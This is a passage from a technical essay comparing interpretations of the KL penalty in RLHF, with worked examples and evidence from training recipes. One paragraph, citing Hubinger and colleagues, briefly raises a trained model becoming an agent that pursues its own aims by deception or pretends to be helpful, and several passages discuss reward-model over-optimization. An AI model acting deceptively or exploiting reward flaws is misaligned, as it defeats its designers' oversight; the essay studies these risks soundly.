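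π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(q(a)/λ).

Successive updates multiply, so their exponents add, and the policy depends on the sum of all the agent's value estimates. An agent without the penalty follows only its latest estimate. Suppose two actions have true values of 1.0 and 0.9, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that follows only its latest estimates picks the worse action 47% of the time, compared with about 1% for an agent that averages 1,000 rounds of estimates.

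Vieillard and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. With a discount of γ = 0.99, the penalized agent's eventual shortfall is at most 200 times the size of its *average* error, which goes to zero if the errors cancel out. For an agent without the penalty, the usual bound is about 20,000 times a weighted average of the errors' *sizes*, which does not shrink when the errors cancel. The penalized agent learns more slowly at first because the penalty holds back every update.

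The proof assumes exact policy updates, which neural networks do not make, so Vieillard and colleagues also tested the penalties in experiments. They added them to DQN, an algorithm for learning to play Atari games, and ran it on a pole-balancing task and the game Asterix. The penalized versions beat plain DQN over a wide range of settings, although too strong a KL penalty sometimes hurt. A KL penalty alone did about as well as KL and entropy penalties together. Their theory gives no reason for an entropy bonus to help by itself, and they leave that question to other work, such as that of Ahmed and colleagues.

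A moving reference also makes the penalty limit how fast the policy changes, not where it ends up. If the agent in the three-response example knows the rewards exactly, one update with λ = 1 gives the policy that a fixed reference gives at β = 1. Two updates give the β = 0.5 policy, and four give the β = 0.25 policy. With more updates, the agent comes to always choose the rare response, which is the unrestricted optimum, even though λ never changed. One could call each update a further stage of deliberation, but then the limit is the number of updates, which λ alone does not set.

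The mathematics doesn't require the KL divergence. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) covers a large class of penalties, with soft Q-learning as a special case. As Vieillard and colleagues summarize it, regularization doesn't harm convergence or the way errors spread, but the guarantees are no better than those for learning without it. The averaging result gives better guarantees, but it depends on the logarithm in the KL divergence, which makes value estimates add.

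RLHF keeps its reference fixed, so the averaging argument does not cover its penalty, but a result in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) does. In some learning problems, a clear margin between the best action and the rest, called the action gap, makes efficient learning possible, and in this analysis the penalty coefficient β plays a similar role. This links β to the computation done in training. The penalty makes that computation more manageable, but it does not measure how much of it the agent does.

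### Updating on evidence

A policy that maximizes reward alone would always give the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and list studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which reward-trained models lost fluency or variety. They argue that collapse would be a mistake even under a perfect reward, because a language model should represent a range of texts.

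One proposal is to treat the reference as a prior, meaning what one believes before seeing any evidence, and the reward as the evidence. The reward-tilted distribution is then the posterior, and training searches for the network whose output distribution is closest to it. Statisticians call this variational inference, in which they replace a distribution that is too hard to work with by the closest one in a family they can handle.

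On this view, designers choose a target distribution and then, separately, a way of approximating it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The target drops every response that contains a curse and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If 2% of the reference's responses contain curses, the probability of every other response rises by a factor of 1.02, and the target is only 0.02 nats from the reference. A developer can train a network to match this target, or leave the network alone and discard any response that contains a curse. A bad result can therefore come from the wrong target or from a poor approximation of the right one.

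The KL divergence depends on the target distribution and not on the method used to sample from it, so it doesn't determine how much computation an answer takes. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, rejection sampling takes 84 draws on average for each answer, while a network that has learned the target needs one, yet the KL divergence is the same in both cases.

In Bayesian statistics, the divergence of the posterior from the prior measures how much the evidence changed one's beliefs, which can have little to do with effort. Opening an envelope to read which of 100 equally likely numbers is inside produces a divergence of 4.6 nats with almost no effort. By contrast, finding out whether a thousand-digit number is prime, starting from even odds, produces at most 0.69 nats and takes a great deal of arithmetic.

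Korbak and colleagues note that maximizing reward without the divergence term degrades the text. They also report that generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RL with the penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches the target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

The first half of that comparison is weaker now than in 2022, because developers of many reasoning models leave the penalty out and still get capable systems. However, variety matters less when the reward checks for a correct answer, and developers can stop training before the policy collapses.

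Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also fits entropy bonuses less well than KL penalties. As Korbak explains in the thesis, most algorithms with an entropy bonus rebuild their target whenever their value estimates change, so they never approximate a fixed posterior.

### Insurance against a wrong reward

The third derivation starts from a game. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, imagine an adversary who watches the agent choose its policy and then subtracts a cost C(y) from the reward of each response. The adversary must pay for this, and the price rises exponentially with the cost. With the constants arranged to match the RLHF objective, the agent maximizes, and the adversary minimizes,

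Σ π(y) [r(y) − C(y)] + β Σ π0(y) [exp(C(y)/β) − 1].

To find the adversary's best move, hold the policy fixed and set the derivative with respect to C(y) to zero. This gives π(y) = π0(y) exp(C(y)/β), or

C(y) = β ln [π(y)/π0(y)].

Substituting this into the first expression turns the second sum into β(1 − 1) = 0 and leaves E[r] − β KL(π‖π0). The penalty that RLHF subtracts from each response's reward is exactly the one the adversary would choose.

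At the optimum, every response again has the same reward once this cost is subtracted. Ortega and Lee compare this to a Nash equilibrium, where each player's mixture of moves leaves the other players indifferent among theirs. Randomizing protects the agent because an adversary can heavily punish a predictable choice.

The same result holds if the adversary can lower rewards without a penalty but must stay within a hard limit, Σ π0(y) exp(C(y)/β) ≤ 1. Every term in that sum is positive, so none can exceed 1, and the adversary can subtract at most β ln(1/π0(y)) from the reward for any response y. At β = 0.25, that is 1.15 points for the rare response and 0.03 for the common one. The penalized objective is then the lowest average reward the policy could earn under any true reward the limit allows.

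*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the link between penalties and adversarial rewards to a broad family of objectives, including reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an equivalence for convex penalties in multi-step problems, and cites similar results by Eysenbach and Levine and by Brekelmans and colleagues. Ortega and Lee also show that other penalties correspond to other adversaries; with no penalty, the adversary cannot change the rewards.

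This reading suits RLHF surprisingly well, given that the adversary is imaginary. Developers train the reward model on text that resembles the reference policy's, so its scores are least trustworthy for responses the reference policy rarely gives. Those are also the scores the adversary can change most. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to limit over-optimization, a similar concern. But the theorem holds for any policy and any reward, so it does not show that real errors stay within the adversary's limit. If a reward model overrates some response by more than β ln(1/π0(y)), the guarantee no longer applies.

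Ortega and Lee think that agents with limited information randomize to protect themselves from bad outcomes. They do not present the adversary as an alternative to bounded rationality.

### Is staying close to the reference a goal or a shortcut?

These readings lead to different advice about whether to keep the penalty. Some researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, regard staying close to web text as a hack. They argue that the best answer to a question is not random, so a well-trained policy should usually end up with almost no entropy. If users want ten different drafts, they say, the reward should include variety. They still find the penalty useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

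If those are the reasons, other ways of restraining the policy may work as well. PPO already limits how far the policy moves in each update, and developers who tune it carefully may be able to drop the penalty. Stopping training early has a similar effect. In the exact calculation above, an agent that stops after k updates with coefficient λ has the same policy as one with a fixed penalty of λ/k.

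Leo Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that, at a given distance from the reference, training with an explicit KL penalty produced a higher score on the reward model but no higher true reward. This is evidence against the idea that the penalty protects against reward errors better than stopping early does.

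Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think it matters a great deal whether the trained model is a true conditional of the original. They treat a language model before reinforcement learning as a text predictor. Conditioning it means asking what text would appear, given that something else is true. They call the claim that RLHF produces such a conditioned predictor the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. The alternative is that training turns the model into an agent with aims of its own. If the model is a predictor, designers can look for a safe condition and choose rewards that produce it. If it is an agent, changing the condition may not stop it from pursuing its aims, possibly by deception.

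A KL penalty would help make the hypothesis true if Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest making the reward the logarithm of a person's estimate that a response has some property. With β = 1, training would then multiply each response's probability by that estimate, as Bayes' rule requires. A bounded reward also helps because it limits the update. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.25, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 55.

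They rate the hypothesis as plausible but uncertain, and they note a problem that no penalty solves. A reward for helpfulness fits both the condition "this is a very helpful AI" and the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

Korbak defends the penalty on the grounds that designers can never be sure they have the right reward, whereas human text contains a great deal of information about what people want. An agent that stays close to human text may act in ways people can understand. This argument is strongest for a system that answers questions from human knowledge. A model that sends queries to a search engine or operates a computer is making decisions in a changing environment, where it is more natural to want the best action than a faithful sample from a distribution.

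In this dispute, neither those who would drop the penalty nor those who would keep it defend it as a way of saving computation.

### Why the formula cannot decide

Exponential growth describes both a savings account and bacteria in a dish, so we can't tell from the formula alone which one we are looking at. Likewise, we can't tell from the KL-penalized objective what the penalty stands for, because every derivation arrives at the same function of the policy, with the same optimum and the same gradients during training. A developer who thinks the penalty stands for an adversary and one who thinks it stands for a limit on computation would train identical networks if they chose the same reference, reward and β.

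Ortega and Lee make the more general point that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. So a derivation shows only that an interpretation is possible, and a good fit to behaviour shows only that the formula is right.

This point applies to a puzzle that Korbak and colleagues leave open. In experiments at Anthropic, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2 KL). The square-root relationship therefore follows from the tilted formula, provided that training passes through something like the tilted policies. It would not be evidence for the Bayesian reading over the others,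 since they all share the formula.

The readings differ in what they take the parts of the formula to be.

| Reading | The reference | The coefficient β |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computation | What the agent does without deliberating | The price of search, per nat |
| Training aid | A starting point, or the latest policy | How strongly to damp or spread out learning |
| Bayesian inference | A prior | How weak the reward is as evidence |
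| Insurance | The behaviour whose reward is hardest to alter | How wrong the reward might be |

Several of these readings can be true at once. The same term can stabilize training and guard against a bad reward model. In both the Bayesian and insurance readings, β expresses distrust of the reward. Only the computational reading is a claim about the resources a machine uses, so we can test it against facts about those resources.

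### Three tests

One test is to count the operations a system performs per answer and see whether the count falls with the KL divergence. For an agent that samples until it accepts a response, the count falls as the penalty weight β rises. A network of fixed size does the same arithmetic for each token whatever β its developers used, so any saving would have to come from shorter answers or from a change in what the arithmetic achieves.

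Behaviour can also test the readings, but only where they imply different behaviour. An agent whose penalty reflects limited computation should move closer to its reference when it has less time, and act as though β were smaller when it has more. The other readings imply nothing about time pressure. Under the conditioning hypothesis, the model should behave outside its training set as the reference would if it had learned one more fact. Hubinger and colleagues point to Gao's finding that a larger model mostly starts RLHF from a better position, which fits a better prior, but they concede that rival hypotheses might have predicted the same. To test the insurance reading, researchers could have people rate responses that the reference gives with different probabilities, and check whether the reward model's errors stay below β ln(1/π0(y)).

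The remaining test is how the best value of the coefficient β would change if a developer's chips cost half as much to run and nothing else changed. If β reflects the cost of computation, its best value should halve. If β reflects the developer's distrust of the reward, its best value should stay the same, but should fall when the developer switches to a more accurate reward model. If the penalty is only a training aid, the best β is whichever value makes learning fastest and most stable, and the developer has to find it by trial and error.

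## Does the way the coefficient is set look like a price on a scarce resource?

Developers publish how they set β, so we can look for evidence on the last of these tests. If β were a price on computation, its value should depend on how much computation a developer has. Some developers choose how far the policy may move, or how random it should be, and let a program adjust β to meet that target. Others fix β at a small value, and many recent recipes set it to zero.

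### Weights that follow a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary. At each step t, the program calculated a relative error,

e_t = clip((KL(π_t‖π0) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2),

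where "clip" replaces anything outside the range with the nearest end of it. The program then updated the coefficient:

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the raw error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the maximum per step. Training starts at the reference, where the divergence is zero, so β falls by 2% a step, halving about every 35 steps, until the divergence reaches 8 nats.

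The idea is older than RLHF. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert traces it to the original PPO paper, which included a variant that doubled or halved β to keep each update near a target size.

Robotics researchers do something similar with the entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues developed from soft Q-learning, at first needed someone to tune the weight of the bonus for each task. A later version takes a target entropy H̄ and requires the policy's average entropy to be at least that high. It adjusts the temperature as it learns:

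α ← α + (step size) × (H̄ − H(π)).

The temperature rises when the policy is too predictable. When the policy is random enough, the temperature falls, though never below zero.

By convention, the target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for the simulated robot HalfCheetah because it has six motors. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. A policy that chooses evenly from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. The motors accept commands between −1 and 1, so a completely random policy has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per motor. The target of −1 per motor is the entropy of a policy that chooses evenly from an interval of width 0.37, less than a fifth of the range. The convention therefore lets the policy's KL divergence from uniform randomness reach 1.69 nats per motor, or 10.2 nats for HalfCheetah,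 at every time step.

Other researchers lower the entropy weight on a schedule during training, as Ahmed and colleagues did. When the schedule ends at zero, the final objective has no entropy bonus.

### The shadow-price reply

All these methods change the weight during a single run, and it can halve in 35 steps while the chips and network stay the same. That looks like a good argument against reading the term as a limit on computation.

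The argument fails if the limit is a budget and the weight is only its price. Economists use the term shadow price for the gain from having one more unit of a scarce resource. Suppose a policy may move at most K nats from its reference, and let V(K) be the highest average reward it can earn within that limit. The usual method for such problems is to maximize

E[r] − β (KL(π‖π0) − K)

and choose the β at which the policy uses exactly K nats. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution again, and that value of β equals the slope of V at K. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.92 nats earns 0.83 at a price of β = 0.5, so a further 0.01 nats would add 0.005 to the reward.

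The price depends on the rewards as well as the budget, because only the ratio of β to the reward scale matters, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes explicit. If all three rewards in the example were ten times larger, the same 0.92 nats would have a price of 5. Similarly, the rent on a plot of land can rise when a railway station opens nearby, even though the size of the plot hasn't changed.

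On this view, a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used finds the price by raising β when the policy uses more than its budget and lowering β when it uses less. A constant β does not fix the budget. With normally distributed rewards, the divergence of σ²/(2β²) given earlier quadruples when the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, doubles.

The changing weight is therefore evidence against the idea that each nat takes a fixed amount of computation, the way each kilowatt-hour of electricity costs a fixed amount of money, but not against a fixed budget of nats. That budget, K, is a limit on computation only if the amount of computation determines its size, so we need to know how people choose K.

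Best-of-n shows what such a target would look like. Beirami and colleagues proved a bound under which a system that makes 16 draws per answer can move at most 1.83 nats from its reference. If chips halved in price, the same budget would cover 32 draws, and the limit would rise to 2.50 nats. With normally distributed rewards, the shadow price is σ/√(2K), so it would fall by about 14%. If each nat instead took a fixed amount of computation, the developer would halve β. Either change would be evidence for the computational reading.

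### What the targets depend on

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 10 nats for continuing a story in a positive tone and 6 nats for writing vivid descriptions. Both tasks used a 774-million-parameter network and two million training continuations of 24 tokens each. In a test with a simulated labeler and a network of only 124 million parameters, the target was 8 nats, between the other two. The tasks differed, so these runs can't isolate the effect of network size, but the target changed between the first two tasks even though the network size and amount of training didn't. A best-of-n system would need at least 1,100 draws per continuation to move 6 nats and about 60,000 to move 10, but Ziegler and colleagues don't connect their targets to any such count. They describe a trade-off between reward and natural-sounding text, since policies that moved further earned more reward but their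 text read worse.

In their rehearsal they knew the reward function, so they could estimate the best possible reward at each divergence and compare their policies with it. After two million continuations the policies were well short of the best, and more training closed most of the gap. The extra computation improved the policy at a given divergence, which is different from being the resource used to move away from the reference.

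In that experiment, the computation needed for search limited the measurement. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). At large divergences, this required more samples than they could feasibly draw. Their trained policies' reward still kept increasing at those divergences.

The convention in soft actor-critic sets the entropy target from the number of motors, so a controller with a network ten times larger, or a processor ten times faster, gets the same target. Controlling more motors may take more computation, but that is a requirement of the task, and a budget should describe what the machine has. The divergence this target allows also depends on the units of the commands. If a motor accepted commands from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1 and nobody rescaled them, a target of −1 would allow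 4.0 nats of divergence from uniform randomness instead of 1.69.

Developers usually define an annealing schedule in fractions of the planned training steps, so its length depends on the amount of computation. But a schedule that ends at zero does so whether the run has a million steps or ten million. If the weight were a price on computation, we would expect it to end higher in the shorter run.

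Researchers who use a fixed coefficient seem to follow custom. Lambert describes modern practice as a small constant β or none. Ai2's training library open-instruct uses 0.05, and the developers of another library, TRL, deleted their version of the Ziegler controller in a rewrite. *REBEL* (2024) also uses 0.05 on a summarization task, both for PPO and for two simpler algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE, although PPO trains an additional network to estimate values. The shared value suggests that the researchers regarded β as part of the problem and the amount of computation as part of the method. This evidence is weak, because a fair comparison needs every algorithm to pursue the same objective.

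Thinking Machines' *rl hyperparams*, a tutorial on reinforcement-learning settings, lists problems that can occur without the penalty, none of which concerns computation: the model exploits flaws in the reward, loses general abilities or produces repetitive text.

A value of 0.05 can also be a very low price. Suppose a checking program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.05, the objective J(π) then allows training to multiply the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, about 485 million. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it has a divergence of 6.9 nats, so it incurs a penalty of 0.35 and gains almost a full point. At the exact optimum, the penalty barely affects accuracy.

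### Recipes without a penalty

GLM-5 is a language model with 744 billion parameters from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. To train it on reasoning problems, the developers started from an existing method and removed its KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026).

The same developers worked hard to save computation elsewhere. They adopted a form of attention (the way a network relates a text's tokens to one another) that cuts the attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. They also rebuilt their training system so that chips would not sit idle while agents worked through long tasks. If the KL term reflected how scarce computation was, a team this short of it would have had a reason to keep the term, but they removed it because learning was faster without it.

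The KL divergence came back in the last stage of GLM-5's training. Training on one kind of task after another had worn away some earlier skills, so the developers trained the model to imitate the checkpoints it had reached at the end of earlier stages. Each token earned the score

ln [π_teacher(token) / π(token)],

whose average over the model's own outputs is −KL(π‖π_teacher). This is the KL penalty with no reward beside it and an earlier checkpoint as the reference. The weight on divergence went from zero in one stage to being the entire objective in a later one. The team was trying to recover lost skills, and the amount of computation available had nothing to do with it.

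Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. That is right if the reference means a fixed starting model, but K2's objective still restrains how the policy changes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a closely similar algorithm that trains in rounds. Its objective has a regularization parameter and favours policies close to the one that began the current round. As with any moving reference, this slows the policy's change in each round without limiting where it ends up.

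A third recipe, *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), trained models to do computer tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Its published settings give the KL coefficient as 0. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that in the team's tests a small KL term made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out.

The collapses were a serious problem. Ivison and colleagues often saw training fail after about 300 steps, and they made three changes to prevent it:

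- They calculated the network's last layer in higher precision, because the program that generated responses and the program that trained on them were giving the same tokens different probabilities.
- They drew 32 responses to each prompt where early runs had drawn 8.
- They made the isolated test computers on which the agents worked more reliable. This alone could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

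With these changes and no KL penalty, their 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.5% to 29.6% on a standard set of terminal tasks. A KL penalty had been partly compensating for rounding errors and unreliable infrastructure.

It is less clear why a small penalty should lower the reward. The arithmetic above suggests that a coefficient near 0.05 would barely lower the reward once training had finished, so the drop probably came from slower learning over a limited number of steps. This fits the reason the GLM-5 developers gave.

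### Where computation does set a limit

Two features of these recipes do depend on computation, and neither is the KL coefficient.

One limit is on how far apart two copies of the policy may be. Large training runs generate responses on some chips and update the network on others, partly so that no chip has to wait. The network may therefore have changed by the time a response is used for training. Ivison and colleagues ignore any token for which the two copies' probabilities differ too much, with a threshold of 0.1. The GLM-5 developers ignore a token if one copy gives it more than twice the probability that the other does. Lambert expects regularization to develop in this direction, because in long tasks the drift between the copies now causes more failures than the drift from the starting model. These limits arise from how the machines work, but their purpose is to keep the training data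 valid. They do not restrict how far the policy can move over the whole run.

The other is the length of the run. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, which took two to three days on a cluster that typically used eight machines. A limited number of small steps can move a policy only a limited distance. In the idealized calculation given earlier, stopping after k updates with coefficient λ has the same result as a fixed penalty of λ/k. A developer with enough compute for only half as many updates therefore ends up with an effective coefficient twice as large. This is how a price on computation should behave, and it is the best support for the computational reading in training practice.

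However, nobody writes λ/k into an objective. It describes any run that stops early, even one with no penalty towards a fixed reference, so it gives no reason to treat the β in RLHF as the same quantity. The number of steps also depends on more than computation. Many of the runs in *Tmax* became unstable before the computing budget ran out.

### Entropy collapse

Reasoning models tend to become very predictable during reinforcement learning, a tendency researchers call entropy collapse. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the basic reason in *UpSkill* with the example of a model that assigns probability 0.7 to the answer "yes" and 0.3 to "no". Ordinary training on text teaches the model to answer "yes" 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so it pushes the model towards always answering "yes".

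In the theory of Ortega and colleagues, an agent becomes less random as it deliberates more. If predictability in trained models came from the same source, a collapsed model should be at least as capable as the original. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tested small models on four sets of maths problems during training. The chance of a correct answer on a single attempt rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell below that of the original model and kept falling. Training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve and less likely to find rare solutions to others. Nguyen and colleagues report that neither KL penalties nor PPO's limit on the size of each update prevented this.

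Asadulaev, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Reinforcement Learning*, connect their analysis to findings by Cui and colleagues in 2025 and Jin and colleagues in 2026 that losing entropy and variety limits what this kind of training can achieve. In their example, a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 30% of the time, and fails otherwise. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 5%. The success rate rises from 60% to 95%, but the chance that a batch of 20 attempts includes method B falls from 99.9% to 64%. The model is then less likely to solve a harder problem that needs both methods together.

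The optimum under a KL penalty would not collapse this way. Both methods earn the same reward, so the tilted formula keeps them equally common, at 47.5% each for the same 95% success rate. That policy is 0.33 nats from the original model, while the collapsed one is 0.80 nats away. An agent trying to conserve nats would not use more than twice as many for the same reward, so the collapse comes from the training process and not from the objective.

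A KL penalty does little to prevent the collapse, since dropping half of the reference's outputs adds only ln 2 nats of KL, a penalty of 0.035 reward points at β = 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues add a KL term with the two policies swapped, which heavily penalizes abandoning old solutions.

We can also ask how random a policy ought to be when computation is plentiful. Take the model that is 70% sure of "yes", and suppose that a checker accepts the result if any of k separate attempts is correct. If the model says "yes" with probability p, its chance of success is

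0.7 [1 − (1 − p)^k] + 0.3 [1 − p^k].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best p for two or more attempts:

p / (1 − p) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/(k − 1)).

Suppose a model is 70% confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and it succeeds if any of its k attempts is right. With a single attempt it should always say "yes". With two attempts it should say "yes" 70% of the time, with five attempts 55%, and with very many attempts close to half the time. An entropy bonus produces these same probabilities when the reward is the logarithm of the model's confidence in each answer and the temperature is k − 1. The best temperature therefore rises with the number of attempts the system can make, whereas a price on computation would have to fall.

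Shah and colleagues trained one model to follow N different strategies, each selected by a number in the prompt, so a user who can run k attempts picks k of the numbers. On grade-school maths problems, this raised the success rate over several attempts by 3.4% on average for a model with 7 billion parameters, without lowering its accuracy on a single attempt. A smaller model got worse. Their objective also includes a KL penalty towards the original model, but the variety comes from a separate reward, with its own weight, for making the strategies distinguishable.

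## Does a KL penalty limit what a trained network computes?

Even if a developer set β by the size of a computing budget, the finished network might not compute any less. For the penalty to limit computation, either a network trained under a strong penalty would have to do less work per answer than one trained under a weak penalty, or the KL divergence in nats would have to track work done at some other stage.

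### Searching at the time of the decision, or before it

A chess program that examines thousands of positions before each move optimizes while it is deciding. *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this direct optimization. In amortized optimization, training fits a network that maps situations straight to answers, so the network handles a new situation without searching. It is called amortized because the computation done in training is spread over many later uses.

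*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) strictly defines amortization for problems where, for each situation x, the task is to find the answer y that minimizes some function f(y; x). A fully amortized model maps x to y and never evaluates f after training, while a semi-amortized model still evaluates f as it works out its answer. A chatbot trained by RLHF is fully amortized, because the reward model scores responses during training but isn't used when the chatbot answers a user. Best-of-n and rejection sampling are direct methods, since they score every draw.

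A trained network can be much faster than a method that solves each problem from scratch. In one of Amos's examples, a network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems that a conventional solver needs 8 seconds to solve equally well. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a network that designs molecules around a given core structure. Training took four to five hours and about 50,000 calls to a scoring program, and the trained network needs no further calls. A rival method that starts a new search for each core structure takes 20 to 25 minutes per structure, so training the network takes about as long as running the rival method on a dozen structures.

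Ortega and colleagues derived their KL cost for a direct optimizer, and a chatbot trained by RLHF isn't one.

### The same arithmetic at every β

A standard language model produces each token in one forward pass, which multiplies the numbers that represent the text by one matrix of weights after another, through a fixed number of layers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications, whatever numbers the matrix holds. Training with a different β changes the numbers in the matrices but not their size, so the work per token is the same at every β.

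The penalty doesn't constrain how a network computes its probabilities either. Suppose one network adds numbers by looking up memorized sums and another does it by carrying digits. If both give the same answers with the same probabilities, they get the same penalty.

### Two cases that separate KL from computation

If a reference model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a policy that copies it exactly needs more than 10,000 forward passes per answer. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is zero, so its KL penalty is zero at any β.

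If a policy gives the same ten-token refusal to every question, and the reference would give that exact refusal once in a billion responses, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 20.7 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 1.04 points, more than the reward for a correct answer when rewards are 0 or 1. A best-of-n system would need at least 2.7 billion draws to reach that divergence. The trained network needs ten forward passes to produce the refusal, and a one-line program could print it without a network.

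In the copying case, the KL divergence leaves out 10,000 forward passes, so it does not limit a system's total computation. A defender of the computational reading can reply that it is meant to count only the additional thought, because in the theory the reference is what the agent does without deliberating. The refusal is harder to explain, because that policy does far less computation than its default and still has a large divergence. Finding the refusal by sampling from the reference would take about a billion draws, but an agent would need them only if it had no other way to find it.

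Choosing the best response to a signal can also be hard to compute when the signal carries little information. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision maker who knows the program that turns a hidden state of the world into a signal, sees the signal, and must choose an action. Liu proves that no fast method always chooses the best action, unless one action is best in every state. (The proof assumes P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.) This holds even if the signal has only two possible values and so carries at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. In the proof, the best action depends on whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy a long logical formula. Finding a nearly best action is also hard. Under a similar conjecture, no fast method can guarantee, after every signal, even a slightly better result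 than ignoring the signal.

### What the exact optimum would require

The reward-tilted distribution π* is easy to write down, but a language model has to produce it one token at a time. Let h be the text so far and let Z(h) be the sum, over every way of finishing the response, of the finish's probability under the reference times exp(reward/β). The tilted policy then chooses the next token a with probability

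π*(a|h) = π0(a|h) Z(h,a) / Z(h),

where Z(h,a) is the same sum after adding a to the text.

Suppose the reference begins with word A or word B equally often. After A, 1% of its responses earn a reward of 1, after B, 10% do, and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.25, exp(1/β) is 54.6, so Z is 0.99 + 0.01 × 54.6 = 1.54 after A and 0.90 + 0.10 × 54.6 = 6.36 after B. The tilted policy therefore begins with B 81% of the time. To match that probability, a network needs an accurate estimate of how the rest of the response is likely to turn out after each word.

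With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so no computer can add them up one by one, and there is often no shortcut. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives an example: for this kind of model, it is intractable to calculate the exact probability that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love". *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves a similar result for the probability that a text has a given length. The proof uses a model that writes random bits, which assign true or false to the variables in a logical formula. The model stops if those values satisfy the formula and writes one more token if they don't. Each step is easy to compute, but the probability of the shorter length is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Calculating it means counting solutions, which computer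 scientists believe is even harder than finding one.

We can break any distribution over texts into next-token steps, but those steps can be hard to compute even when the texts are easy to generate. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) discusses texts that consist of a number followed by its prime factors, an example it credits to earlier work by Wu. They are easy to generate by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right, with no memory except the text itself, must factor the number it has just written.

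Sometimes no network of a practical size can represent the optimum. One example is a target that excludes every response that fails some yes-or-no test. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are an efficient language model and an efficient test for which no efficient language model can produce all the responses that pass and none that fail. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) studies sharpening, which concentrates a model on its own most likely responses. Sharpening is the tilted formula with the reference's log-probability as the reward and β close to zero. The sharpened model may not fit into a network of the same design as the original.

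These are worst-case results, built from logical formulas and number puzzles. Rewards for politeness or for correct arithmetic may be much easier to handle. Still, the results show that the formula for the optimum does not guarantee that a network can reach it.

A network's score is J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), so it falls short of the maximum, β ln Z, by β times its divergence from the tilted policy π*, not from the reference. Suppose a network is too small to tell apart two equally common kinds of question. The right answer is "yes" for one kind and "no" for the other, a right answer earns 1 point, and the reference gives each answer half the time. At β = 0.25 the tilted policy is right 98% of the time. The small network must answer both kinds alike, so it is right half the time whatever it does, and its best policy at any β is to match the reference, with zero divergence from it. It scores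 0.50, compared with a maximum of 0.83. A larger network could close that gap, but lowering β could not.

Real policy networks fall short in a similar way. In tests on simulated robots, *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) found that a network that outputs its action distribution directly was near-optimal, but in some cases missed a better distribution that further optimization could find. This shortfall is a limit on computation in the ordinary sense, because it comes from the network's size and training, and more computation at the time of use can reduce it.

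### Draws that someone pays for during training

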